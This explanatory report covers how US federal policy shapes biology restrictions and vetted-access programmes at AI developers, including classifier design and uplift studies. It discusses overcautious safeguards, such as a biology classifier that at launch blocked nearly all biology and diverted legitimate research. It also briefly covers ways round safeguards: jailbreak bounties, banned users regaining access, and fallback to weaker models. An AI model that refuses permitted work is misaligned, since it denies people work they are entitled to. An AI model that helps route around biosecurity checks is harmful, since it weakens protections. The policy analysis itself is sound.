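# How the US government shapes biology restrictions and access rules in AI models

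## Who sets the rules for biology in AI models

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, limit what those models will do in biology. A chatbot that explains how vaccines work may refuse to help make a virus spread more easily, and a scientist whose laboratory the company has checked may get answers that an anonymous user does not. The companies write these rules themselves, and no federal statute specifies what the rules must contain. But federal agencies fund much of American biology research, buy AI systems, license exports and test some models before release, and each of these activities gives officials some influence over the rules. Outsiders can't easily judge how much, because companies seldom have to explain where a rule came from.

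### Basic terms

Dual-use biology is biological knowledge or work that serves medicine or research but could also help someone cause harm. Drug discovery carries the same risk. *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences*, a report for Congress (Kuiken, 2023), describes an experiment in which researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals retrained a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 candidates that met the researchers' threshold, including the nerve agent VX. The firm made none of them, and a computer-generated design is some way from a working weapon. But the researchers got the harmful tool by reversing the useful tool's goal, so a developer cannot simply delete the dangerous part.

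Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model over what they could do with other available tools. A model that recites a textbook gives little uplift to anyone who owns the textbook. Kuiken also recounts a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students got chatbots to name potential pandemic pathogens and point them to laboratory methods. That is worrying, but measuring uplift requires a second group doing the same task without a chatbot, and information alone does not give a novice the skill to carry out an experiment. The method for measuring uplift is also unsettled. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is accepting public comments until February 2027 on a draft titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the institute's current term for advanced AI.)

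A content restriction is a rule on what a model will answer or do. The developer enforces it by training the model to decline or by running separate software that checks requests and answers. An access rule governs who may use a model, or a less restricted version of it, and on what conditions. Kuiken's examples from 2023 were registration, authentication and screening of users. In practice, access rules often end up fixing problems that content restrictions cause. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) gives a small example. Researchers designing an mpox vaccine could not at first use the online interface to AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structure of proteins, because its developers had planned to block design work on certain viral sequences. After several weeks, those particular researchers were allowed to use it.

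General-purpose models learn from all kinds of text, code and images, while biological AI models learn mainly from biological data such as DNA or protein sequences. Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, says that language models mostly increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen. Some biological models could also increase the maximum possible harm by helping to design a new pathogen that existing medicines do not stop. Hopkins adds that this distinction is becoming less clear because language models can now work directly with biological ones. A model's size is a poor guide to its danger. Evo 2, the largest biological model when Hopkins wrote, was smaller than the leading general-purpose models, but the data used to train such a model may give it more worrying biological abilities than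 theirs. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), treats general-purpose models, biological data and biological AI tools as separate governance problems.

### What federal law covers

Congress has passed no law giving an agency broad authority over the development or use of AI, including in biology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in November 2026. The United States also has no overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from the rules of the Federal Select Agent Program. Under that program, the Departments of Health and Human Services and Agriculture regulate who may possess, use and transfer certain pathogens and toxins that they judge a severe threat to health and safety.

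The programme governs physical material, so its penalties apply to a person who possesses a listed virus but not to a company whose chatbot describes one. AI may also weaken control over the material itself. Kuiken reports that researchers have argued a generative model could redesign a listed toxin so that its DNA no longer resembles the sequence on the list.

Much of the remaining policy comes from executive orders, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines as directives from the president to officials within the executive branch. An order binds agencies, and it binds a company only where a statute already lets the government command companies or where an agency writes the order's requirements into a grant or contract. Two White House policies of 2026, on high-risk research and on DNA orders, work through grants. Their duties fall on scientists who take federal money and on their suppliers,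 and mostly don't apply to developers of AI models.

### The agencies and their powers

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) writes research policy for the whole government. It influences laboratories indirectly, by drafting conditions that the grant-making agencies then apply. The health agencies, especially the National Institutes of Health (NIH), control the funding and can suspend or withdraw it.

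NIST, part of the Commerce Department, develops standards and guidelines that industry may adopt. It also houses the government's AI testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed again in 2026. According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is responsible for signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including biosecurity. That mandate does not let the centre compel a company to hand over or change a model.

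The centre's own position is uncertain. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, under the OSTP director and the National Cyber Director, according to a report by the news site The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later, an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026), said centre officials were reporting informally to a White House office and raised concerns about independence. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, though the draft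 on uplift came out later that month. A developer that signed a voluntary agreement to work with a standards body may now be dealing with the president's staff.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in Commerce, can impose binding requirements on companies. It runs export controls on dual-use goods, software and technology, and can require a licence before a company sends a controlled item abroad or releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export").

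The Energy Department contributes expertise. A 2023 order required it to build tools for testing whether models can produce biological, chemical or nuclear threats. It also sits on a testing task force with Defense, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and NIH. According to NIST, the task force had drawn on more than ten agencies by May 2026. The purchasing agencies can set terms as buyers. NIST announced that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has an agreement with the AI centre to support evaluation during procurement.

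### Three documents, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, came closest to a binding federal rule on AI and biology. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that could pose a serious risk to security. The first example was a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make or use biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The definition covered models even if their developers had added safeguards.

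Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government command companies. Developers of such models had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find flaws. Until NIST had written guidance on those tests, the reports had to include the results of any testing on whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop or acquire. The order applied this duty to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By Hopkins's figures, training Evo 2 took 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than twenty times the biological threshold and about a fortieth of the general one.

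The rule required companies only to report and did not specify which questions their models should refuse. A separate part of the order directed agencies to require, as a condition of their grants, that recipients buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the month before Evo 2 appeared, and the reporting duty lapsed with it. The condition on DNA purchases returned in Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on May 5, 2025. The new order does not mention AI. It concerns "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, and that could have significant consequences for society. It also directed OSTP to revise or replace a 2024 policy on the oversight of risky research, one day before that policy was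 due to take effect. Institutions with federal funding had already prepared to comply with the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

Executive Order 14292 requires every federal life-science grant or contract to include a term under which a violator may immediately lose current funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years. A single researcher's violation may count against the whole institution. For research without federal funding, Trump told OSTP to draw up a strategy within 180 days and to propose legislation for any gaps in the government's authority, so the White House evidently thought its existing powers might not cover private laboratories. OSTP also had 90 days to replace the rules on DNA screening and 120 days to replace those on risky research.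 The new screening rules came out in November 2026, about fifteen months late, and the new research rules in July 2026, about ten months late.

America's AI Action Plan followed on July 23, 2025, with more than 90 policy goals, according to the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan*. Hopkins summarises three main biosecurity measures. Institutions with federal research funding would have to use DNA suppliers that screen both sequences and customers, and this would be enforced rather than left to voluntary attestation. Suppliers would get a way to share data so that they could notice a customer splitting a dangerous order among them. The AI centre would work with developers to evaluate leading models for national security risks, including biological ones. The plan was not binding by itself, and Bullock (2025) wrote in *Ten Highlights of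 the White House’s AI Action Plan*, on the day of its release, that its value would depend on later executive orders and agency action. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, dealt mainly with cybersecurity and broadly kept to the voluntary approach, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### A scale of influence

These measures differ in what happens to someone who says no, and that gives a way of ranking them.

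| Form of influence | What refusal costs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binding order | Legal penalties | An export licence requirement; the reporting duty of 2023–25 |
| Condition on money | Loss of current and future grants | The funding terms in Executive Order 14292 |
| Contract term | Loss of the sale, or a claim for breach | An agency that specifies safeguards in a model it buys |
| Request | Nothing formal | An official who asks a company to delay a release |
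| Voluntary guidance | Nothing formal | NIST's draft on measuring uplift |
| Company acting in anticipation | Nothing, since no official has acted | A developer that tightens its limits ahead of a law it expects |

This ranking is by legal force, but a measure that ranks lower can have more practical effect. The 2023 reporting duty was binding, yet it left every content restriction to the companies. The threat of losing grants matters a great deal to a university but very little to an AI company that has none. A request may also carry more pressure than its wording suggests. The AI centre and BIS, which licenses exports, both belong to the Department of Commerce, which said in 2025 that the two would regularly collaborate. A developer may therefore worry that refusing a voluntary test from the centre would affect its export licences. The shared department alone doesn't show whether any company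 has reasoned that way about biology.

### Telling a government rule from a company's own

The best evidence that a restriction came from government is an order, grant term or contract clause that describes the restriction and predates it. Without such a document, the scope of the restriction can indicate its origin. If a company blocks a feature only for foreign nationals, or only in the version it sells to an agency, and that boundary matches the limits of some federal power, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A company's own account also helps, but the company may prefer to blame the government for an unpopular limit, or to take credit for one it had no choice about.

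The National Academies attribute the plan for the AlphaFold 3 block to the model's developers. Biden's order was in force when the National Academies heard about the block in October 2024, but the order's reporting rule did not require one, and the timing alone is little evidence that the order led to it.

The withdrawal of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 is a better test of its influence. If the order had been keeping the companies' limits on biology in place, those limits should have loosened afterward. The Congressional Research Service's account of 2026 suggests they did not. OpenAI published a framework in May that covers biological risks, and it has offered up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past all of ChatGPT's biological safeguards. This is evidence against the order being the main cause, though companies may still be keeping their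 limits for fear of the next law or the next administration.

Companies can also influence government rules. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments require leading developers to test for catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and to answer to a public agency. If Congress enacts something similar, Anthropic's practice will match the law because the company helped write it. The hardest case to prove is that a company acted because it expected government rules, since this leaves no government document. The most convincing evidence would be the company's internal records from the time of the decision, which outsiders rarely see.

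## What commercial models block in biology and why

Anthropic sells one AI model under two names. Any customer can use Claude Fable, which has tight limits on biology. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Claude Mythos has looser limits, and only customers vetted by Anthropic can use it. Because the two products share an underlying model, differences in how they handle biology mostly reflect Anthropic's restrictions. The company has also explained how those restrictions work and why it chose them, so Fable is a good place to look for signs of government influence.

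### How Fable handles a biology request

Anthropic starts with a written set of rules, which it calls the classifier's constitution, describing which biology content Fable may and may not handle. It uses these rules to develop training data for a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that runs alongside Fable and checks both requests and answers.

Anthropic's August 2026 post *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* sorts biology content into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely benign and clearly benign. The classifier is meant to flag everything in the first two groups, and Anthropic also lets it flag some very likely benign requests as a safety margin. A smaller margin helps ordinary users but makes the classifier more likely to miss a dangerous request disguised as routine research.

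A conversation can usually continue after a flag. In the Claude apps, the system reruns the request on an older Opus model, tells the user it has switched, and labels the answer with that model's name. After this fallback, according to Anthropic's help pages, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and it may fall back again if the flagged request is still in the conversation. Developers who reach Fable through the programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves. The classifier also checks files, web search results and the model's memory of earlier chats, so, as Anthropic warns, a user can trigger a block with text they never typed.

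In June the fallback model was Opus 4.8. By August it was Opus 5, which Anthropic says is less capable in biology than Fable and so would be less help to a malicious user. The Opus models also have narrower safeguards than Fable. Their classifier is meant to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons, according to Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. A research question that sets off Fable's classifier can therefore get a full answer from Opus, so in most cases the restriction lowers the quality of the help without withholding it.

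### The June block and the August rewrite

At launch, Fable's classifier flagged nearly everything in biology. Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, a guide for developers, listed laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms among the blocked subjects and said the fallback would cover every topic related to biology. Anthropic says in its August post that it chose a broad classifier because it was quick to deploy and let people in other fields use the model at once. Refining the classifier first would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

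On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower version of its biology classifier. Its staff had rewritten the constitution, the set of rules used to produce the classifier's training data, to describe harmless uses in detail, and had asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research content. In Anthropic's testing, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products.

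The 85% figure is a relative reduction, so where the old classifier would have caused 100 fallbacks, the new one causes about 15. Readers can't work out from it how many fallbacks there were before the change, or what share of the remaining ones are mistakes. Anthropic has also described the figure in two ways. The August post applies it to biology-related fallbacks in general, while *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September release announcement, applies it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The September wording fits better with what the company says it changed. Requests about research and development in the life sciences still go to Opus, so working biologists are unlikely to see 85% fewer interruptions.

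The current version keeps the same division. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable keeps strong biology safeguards and that organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos instead. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* says Fable's safeguards block or limit its performance in risky areas.

### Three requests

Suppose a patient shares a blood test and asks what a high liver-enzyme reading means. In June, the classifier would probably have flagged the question, and Opus 4.8 would have answered instead of Fable. Since August, Fable should answer it directly, because Anthropic lists interpreting lab results as an example of what the rewrite allows. The classifier may still flag the question by mistake, perhaps because of something else in the attached file, but the patient would lose little because Opus can explain a liver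 test.

When a chemist at a drug company asks how to make a candidate molecule bind more tightly to its target, Fable routes the request to Opus 5, even though this is routine work aimed at producing a medicine. Anthropic counts molecular design as dual-use, along with virology and toxicology. The nerve-agent experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals showed that there is some reason to do so. A classifier cannot determine from one request what the chemist will do with the answer. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom.

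The chemist does get an answer, but from a weaker model, Opus 5. According to Anthropic's September announcement, the company gave the stronger model, Mythos 5.1, open-source protein-design tools and had two outside organisations test its designs in the laboratory. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs bound to their target, compared with 10–15% typically in the field. The announcement has no matching figure for Opus 5, so we don't know how much the chemist loses, but for this kind of work it could be a lot.

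A virologist asks for help planning experiments on how a dangerous virus spreads. Fable's classifier flags the request, which then goes to Opus 5. Opus has its own classifier, and this subject is much closer to what that classifier is meant to detect. If it also flags the request, the virologist gets no help from either model. The work may be for a vaccine, and developing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it is meant to protect against. Rewording the request would not solve the problem, because Anthropic lacks information about the person asking. For such users, Anthropic has a separate programme that checks who they are and then lifts some of the limits.

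### Safeguards at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has used a different design, with two checks in sequence, according to its August 2025 system card for GPT-5. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether the answer falls into a prohibited category. If it does, ChatGPT withholds the answer, and OpenAI can ban the account. The fast classifier can flag too much without much harm, because a flag only triggers the second check. With Fable, a flag immediately moves the user to a weaker model, so every mistaken flag affects the user.

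In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, from the same month, Google DeepMind reported that the model had reached an early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google added safeguards before establishing that the model had reached the full threshold. OpenAI similarly said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Both companies have released much stronger models since then, so the exact boundaries may have moved. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said that other developers had taken steps similar to its own when releasing their strongest biology capabilities.

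### The companies' thresholds and tests

Anthropic has two risk thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known kinds of weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, and the company kept Fable 5's biology safeguards. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2.

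Anthropic writes these thresholds, can change them, and decides whether a model has crossed them. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company updated the threshold for novel weapons shortly before testing Mythos 5.1 against it. An update can make a threshold stricter or looser.

Fable's restrictions cover much more than instructions for known weapons, although Anthropic does not think the model has reached CB-2. In its September report, Anthropic explains this as caution. Tests clearly showed that models from 2025 could not meaningfully help a skilled person do dangerous research. The evidence for current models is no longer clear, so Anthropic restricts a wide range of research questions while it remains uncertain. In the August post, the company was more definite, saying its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, including capabilities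 not available anywhere else. The two statements are in some tension, but both can be true if Anthropic is confident that Fable helps with known weapons and unsure how much it helps experts with new ones. Its two threshold decisions suggest that this is its view.

The most detailed recent test results come from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. Graders estimated that matching the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which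 ideas were new or which technical details mattered.

These results support the claim that Mythos saves experts a lot of time. They are weaker evidence that it helps experts do something dangerous they otherwise couldn't, because graders and participants estimated the time savings and the plans scored badly on feasibility. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each of these system cards, agrees that the model is below CB-2. But he objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have crossed the threshold, and he doubts that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Both concerns are serious because Anthropic uses the threshold to decide when to add safeguards.

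Anthropic's August post also cites the US intelligence community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, which says that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes and that advances in biotechnology could lead to novel threats. The assessment supports the claim that capable and hostile users exist, but the inference that access to a frontier model could accelerate their programmes is Anthropic's own.

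On the public evidence, the government's only part in Fable 5's original biology block was to supply a reason for it. Citing a public assessment is different from following an instruction, and the August post describes the launch block as the company's choice and mentions no agency that asked for it. The timing also suggests that the choice was the company's, because the model already had the block when it launched, before the US government issued the export control directive that interrupted its availability in June. Officials may still have expressed a view in private.

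### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) provides the best experimental evidence on uplift in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together represent a virology workflow, to see how many would complete the core set.

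Only four or five people in each group finished, about 5% of the group with AI and 7% of the group without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that its success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the other group's, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a small harm to a substantial benefit.

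This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It also shows why a high score on a written biology test can mislead, since such a test leaves out practical skill. But because so few participants finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The trial provides less evidence about Fable 5, because the models it tested were about a year older. Anthropic says models of that generation were well short of helping a skilled user with dangerous research, so its account and the trial's results mostly agree about 2025. The two have not been compared on 2026 models. The trial also studied novices, whereas Anthropic's August argument for the research block is mainly about sophisticated actors, who already have the laboratory skills the novices lacked and know how to make a dangerous project look ordinary.

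*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology. 70% said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years, and they saw the main danger as a lower barrier for less skilled actors and states. The trial is a reason to doubt that AI had already lowered that barrier by mid-2025, but it doesn't settle the two-to-three-year forecast.

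The trial had a comparison group, but it tested old models with inexperienced users. Anthropic's exercise used a current model and experts but had no comparison group. A trial comparing experienced biologists using a 2026 model with equally experienced biologists using only older tools would test the research block much more directly. Until someone runs one, the case for restricting professional work depends on how heavily a company weighs a rare but catastrophic outcome.

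### Working scientists in the September report

Anthropic's September report describes five real cases in which people used Claude in ways that the company thought could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified. It says that the people involved are working scientists and that it does not assert that they intended harm. To protect them, it withheld their names, institutions and countries, along with the specific agents and techniques in the toxin cases, so outsiders cannot check its judgement.

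Two of the cases concerned research that could make dangerous viruses more harmful or more transmissible. In one, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, which led Anthropic to investigate. It found a service that dozens of life scientists were using from countries where the company does not offer Claude. Anthropic shut down the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. In the other case, the classifiers blocked a researcher's work on the stronger models. Anthropic judged that weaker models gave the researcher mostly clerical help.

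The classifier allowed most of the work in the remaining cases. Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour for a study of how a family of viruses avoids the immune system, and the classifier let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with therapeutic goals, and the classifier blocked little of what they did. Anthropic says it intended this, because the classifier is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. It banned these two researchers under an access rule, for using Claude from unsupported regions.

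None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos, so they don't test Fable's broader classifier. They do show a weakness in the fallback, because Fable now sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5, the model that drafted the grant application. If the same customer had gone to Fable, the classifier might well have flagged the request and passed it to Opus 5. Anthropic claims only that the fallback denies customers Fable's extra ability, and it would still have done that here.

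The cases also show that a classifier can determine little from the content of a request alone. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Tightening the classifier enough to stop the few worrying projects would also have stopped many of the others. Anthropic concludes that it can offer its strongest biology capabilities safely only through programmes that verify the user. It had a commercial interest in that conclusion because it was already building such a programme, but the cases support it. In the toxin projects, the warning signs included the researchers' institutions and their links to state programmes, and a single request contains little of that information.

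### The cost of blocking too much

The public complaints about Fable's safeguards are mostly anecdotal. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes users whose harmless requests set off the classifier and whose sessions sometimes stopped mid-task. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards, though he meant safeguards in general, including those for cybersecurity. These accounts establish that the blocks annoyed customers and cost Anthropic some business, but not how many experiments the blocks delayed or whether any drug project suffered.

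In reply, Anthropic told Axios in June that it was being conservative at first and would loosen the safeguards over time, which it did in August. It also argues that a fallback is much milder than a refusal. In June help text quoted by Constellation Research, it said that Opus should give a helpful answer to most biology questions that Fable blocks.

Those replies work well for patients and students, but they help professional researchers much less, and researchers have the most to gain from a stronger model. In August, Anthropic wrote that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". A researcher who falls back to Opus 5 is no worse off than the previous year, but has a weaker tool than a colleague in physics or a competitor with access to Mythos.

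Anthropic has not published how many legitimate research requests Fable diverts, and nobody can count the attacks that diverting requests has prevented. If the model gives experts significant help towards a weapon, preventing that justifies slower answers for many honest chemists. If it mainly speeds up literature reviews, the delays look unjustified for routine drug discovery, though still defensible for the most dangerous parts of virology. Existing tests don't distinguish well between these possibilities, which is a reason to restrict the most hazardous subjects first and to let identifiable researchers past the broader block quickly.

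## Vetted access for life scientists

A virologist whose questions set off the classifiers on both Fable and Opus has to tell the company who she is to get help. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer vetted access to life scientists. An institution applies for a less restricted model, the company checks the institution and its purpose, and the scientists it approves can then use the model. Anthropic says it developed its programme with the US government. OpenAI runs several programmes and doesn't mention government involvement in most of them.

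### How a laboratory gets approved

OpenAI has published more of its procedure than Anthropic has, so its forms are the better guide to what applicants go through. Organisations fill in one form to request looser biology limits on OpenAI's ordinary models and another to request access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models that OpenAI built for life-science research.

In both cases an institution applies through a named person. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, that person must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and must describe a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A hospital that wants to study drug-resistant bacteria should meet the last requirement more easily than a marketing agency with the same request. For the research preview of GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's *Request access* adds a government ID check and asks for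 research with a clear public benefit.

To check oversight, OpenAI's biology form asks applicants to attest that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees the programme. The insider controls include regular reviews of who has access, dividing privileged jobs among several people, and background checks "where appropriate". For an older programme for selected institutions, OpenAI says it also considers biosafety and security controls. The published terms rely on documents and attestations and describe no laboratory visits, so OpenAI largely trusts institutions' accounts of themselves. Under the contract, a false answer or a failure to report a change is a material breach.

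After approval for GPT-Rosalind, an owner or administrator of the organisation must still accept the terms and price and authorise activation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Each approved scientist then needs permission to use the model. The approval does not cover other departments of the same university, and a university email address is not enough to get access.

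Once approved, a customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access, under the biology terms. OpenAI can, at its sole discretion, suspend access without a refund, demand more documents or add conditions. Approved organisations may use GPT-Rosalind only for internal work, so a start-up cannot build a public chatbot on it.

Anthropic also keeps approved users' Mythos data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, according to its November product page. This could put off a drug company with an unpatented molecule. Anthropic is building a system that would store the data on the customer's own infrastructure instead. Until that is ready, some cybersecurity customers can carry over existing agreements that Anthropic won't keep their data to Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic announced no such exception for life scientists.

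Approval also leaves many safeguards in place. OpenAI's older programme allows more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks anything associated with weaponisation or other acute risks, according to the company's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Anthropic gives approved life scientists biology safeguards designed for professional research and keeps all its other safeguards on, including those against hacking. Neither company has published exactly what its models will refuse an approved user. The virologist can expect far fewer interruptions, but the model may still refuse to help with her most dangerous experiments.

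### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it offered the model only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, "in collaboration with the US government", and said that a broader trusted access programme would follow soon. Biologists had no equivalent to Project Glasswing, the invitation-only scheme through which the cyberdefenders got access. Glasswing had given about 200 firms access to Mythos models by early June, according to Fortune (2026).

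Life scientists first heard about vetted access in August, when Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientists around the world. Anthropic said that researchers in biology and chemistry would be able to use only its Opus models for now. It also said that it was working "in partnership with the US government" on a programme to let life-science professionals use Mythos-class models, and that it had enrolled the first participants.

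In September the programme was named the Life Sciences Verification Program and added a newer model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at that point, and that it was coordinating with the government to add more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". The trade publication Research & Development World described the programme as invitation-only.

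By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. The model's product page doesn't mention a restriction to US organisations or say that foreign ones can apply, so a laboratory in Toronto, for example, can't tell from the page whether it is eligible.

How much a successful applicant gains depends on their work. Protein designers often start by making a binder, a molecule that attaches to a chosen target in the body. In Anthropic's published results from a 24-hour binder-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to everyone, scored 82.6% with its safeguards turned off. The underlying models perform similarly on this task, so much of the benefit of joining the programme probably comes from the looser safeguards. Anthropic gave no score for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, the version most customers have, so the size of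 that benefit is unknown.

In the September results, the binders that Mythos 5.1 designed for three targets attached about ten times more strongly than the best designs entered in public competitions run by the company Adaptyv Bio. For one target, a protein from the Nipah virus, Anthropic compared Mythos's design only with entries aimed at the same part of the protein. An entry aimed at a different part did about as well as Mythos's design.

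Scientists outside the restricted subjects have little reason to apply. On a broad test of computer-based scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards.

### What the government did

In its September announcement, Anthropic used the phrase "in partnership with the US government" to describe both developing the programme and enrolling its first participants. The phrase could mean that officials picked the laboratories, wrote the criteria that Anthropic applied, or commented on a draft. The reference to enrolment suggests that they did more than comment on a policy. They may have suggested laboratories they already knew, or checked names against records that a company can't see. But Anthropic did not say that the government chose or approved anyone, and it published no selection criteria that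 outsiders could compare with an agency's own rules.

Anthropic did not name the agency either. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, is an obvious candidate, and so is BIS, which administers the export controls. The health agencies are also possible, because they know the most about which laboratories handle dangerous pathogens. These are guesses based on each agency's general duties, and more than one may have taken part.

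There is better evidence about the restriction to US organisations, which very probably came from the government because it appeared right after a federal intervention and follows the national border. Biosafety alone would not explain it, since a well-run laboratory in Britain is no more dangerous than one in the United States. The limit also does not look like Anthropic's own preference. Before it released Mythos 5, the company had announced that it was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. After the export controls of June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, mainly for cybersecurity. In September, Anthropic described the availability of Mythos 5.1 in almost the same words.

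OpenAI's experience suggests that the US-only limit had more to do with Mythos, and perhaps with its hacking ability, than with a general policy on biology. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide in early June, about a week before Anthropic launched Mythos 5. If the government had wanted to keep all strong biology models in the US, it would probably have stopped OpenAI too. The comparison isn't perfect, because the June version of Rosalind was built on GPT-5.5 and officials may have thought it less capable than Mythos.

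Vetted access seems to have been Anthropic's idea. The company announced its plan for a broader programme when it launched Mythos 5, before the export controls, and it had a commercial reason to want one because Fable was of little use to professional biologists. The government was already involved with Mythos by then, so the plan may have reflected private discussions. On the public evidence, though, the most likely account is that Anthropic decided to exempt vetted biologists from the block, and that the government had a real say in who got access first and how soon foreigners could get it.

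It is unclear how much control the government had over which laboratories took part. An export licence or a written agreement may have required its consent, or Anthropic may have been free to enrol a laboratory over an official's objection. The application route that opened in November makes it less likely that the government closely vets every participant, because checking a stream of applicants takes far more staff than approving a short list. Officials could still be reviewing particular cases, such as foreign applicants.

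### OpenAI's programmes

The Life Science Research Special Access Program is OpenAI's oldest and most exclusive programme of this kind. It is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, which request an application through their account representative. OpenAI says it takes a conservative approach and admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing useful work.

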